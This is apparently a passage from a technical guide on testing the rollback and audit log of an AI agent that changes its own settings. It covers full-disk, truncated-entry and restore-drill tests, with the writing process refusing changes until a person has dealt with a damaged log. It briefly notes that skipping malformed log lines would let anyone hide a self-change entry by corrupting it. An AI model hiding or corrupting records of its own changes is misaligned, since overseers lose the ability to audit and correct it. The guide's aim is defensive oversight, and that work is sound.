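| Truncated log entry | Cut the last line in half, once before its checkpoint was sent and once after | In the first case the routine moves the fragment and carries on; in the second it stops |
| Restore drill | Restore an old version on another machine | All digests match the log, and the harness there works with the old settings |

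The full-disk test often fails at first, because going back to version 42 and logging ROLLED_BACK also take space. The log can have its own partition, or the writing process can keep a spare file of a few megabytes and delete that file when it needs room.

The truncation test must distinguish a crash from tampering. The procedure flushes each entry before it sends a checkpoint, so a crash can leave a partial entry only if no checkpoint covers it yet. If a checkpoint covers a partial entry, something damaged the log later. The agent in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) keeps a log of how past tasks turned out, and the code that reads it skips every malformed line with a warning. This is sensible for notes that help an agent choose a strategy, where losing one line does little harm, but in a record of self-changes it would let anyone hide an entry by damaging it.

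When the routine stops because of a damaged log, it must also leave all the files alone. Kingsbury flipped single bits in the snapshot files on two of five machines. One became the leader and classified the store that held every message as orphaned, and both machines then deleted the store's files. The check in `recover` comes before step e because a log with missing entries could likewise make version 42 look like a folder that nobody ever promoted. After such a stop, the agent can keep working with the current version if its digests match the signed baseline, but the writing process should refuse changes until a person has dealt with the log.

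The restore drill tests whether the snapshots are usable, ideally with a version chosen at random. For version 42, the tester restores s-42 to an empty folder on another machine, compares the digests with the log and starts a harness there. A command that takes 40 seconds should stop after 30. If it finishes, the harness is still using the new limit.

The drill should also cover awkward starting states, such as a config.json with no "timeout_sec" line or a change that created a third file. Sah and colleagues argue that an undo that works in the state where the agent made the change may fail in a different one. The tester should compare the whole folder with its earlier state, including permissions, and not just the files listed in the log entry. Sah and colleagues tested a program that compared the state before and after each change and traced the change's operations. In one test, it found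 the missing effect in all 300 incomplete lists of effects and raised no false alarms on 300 complete lists.
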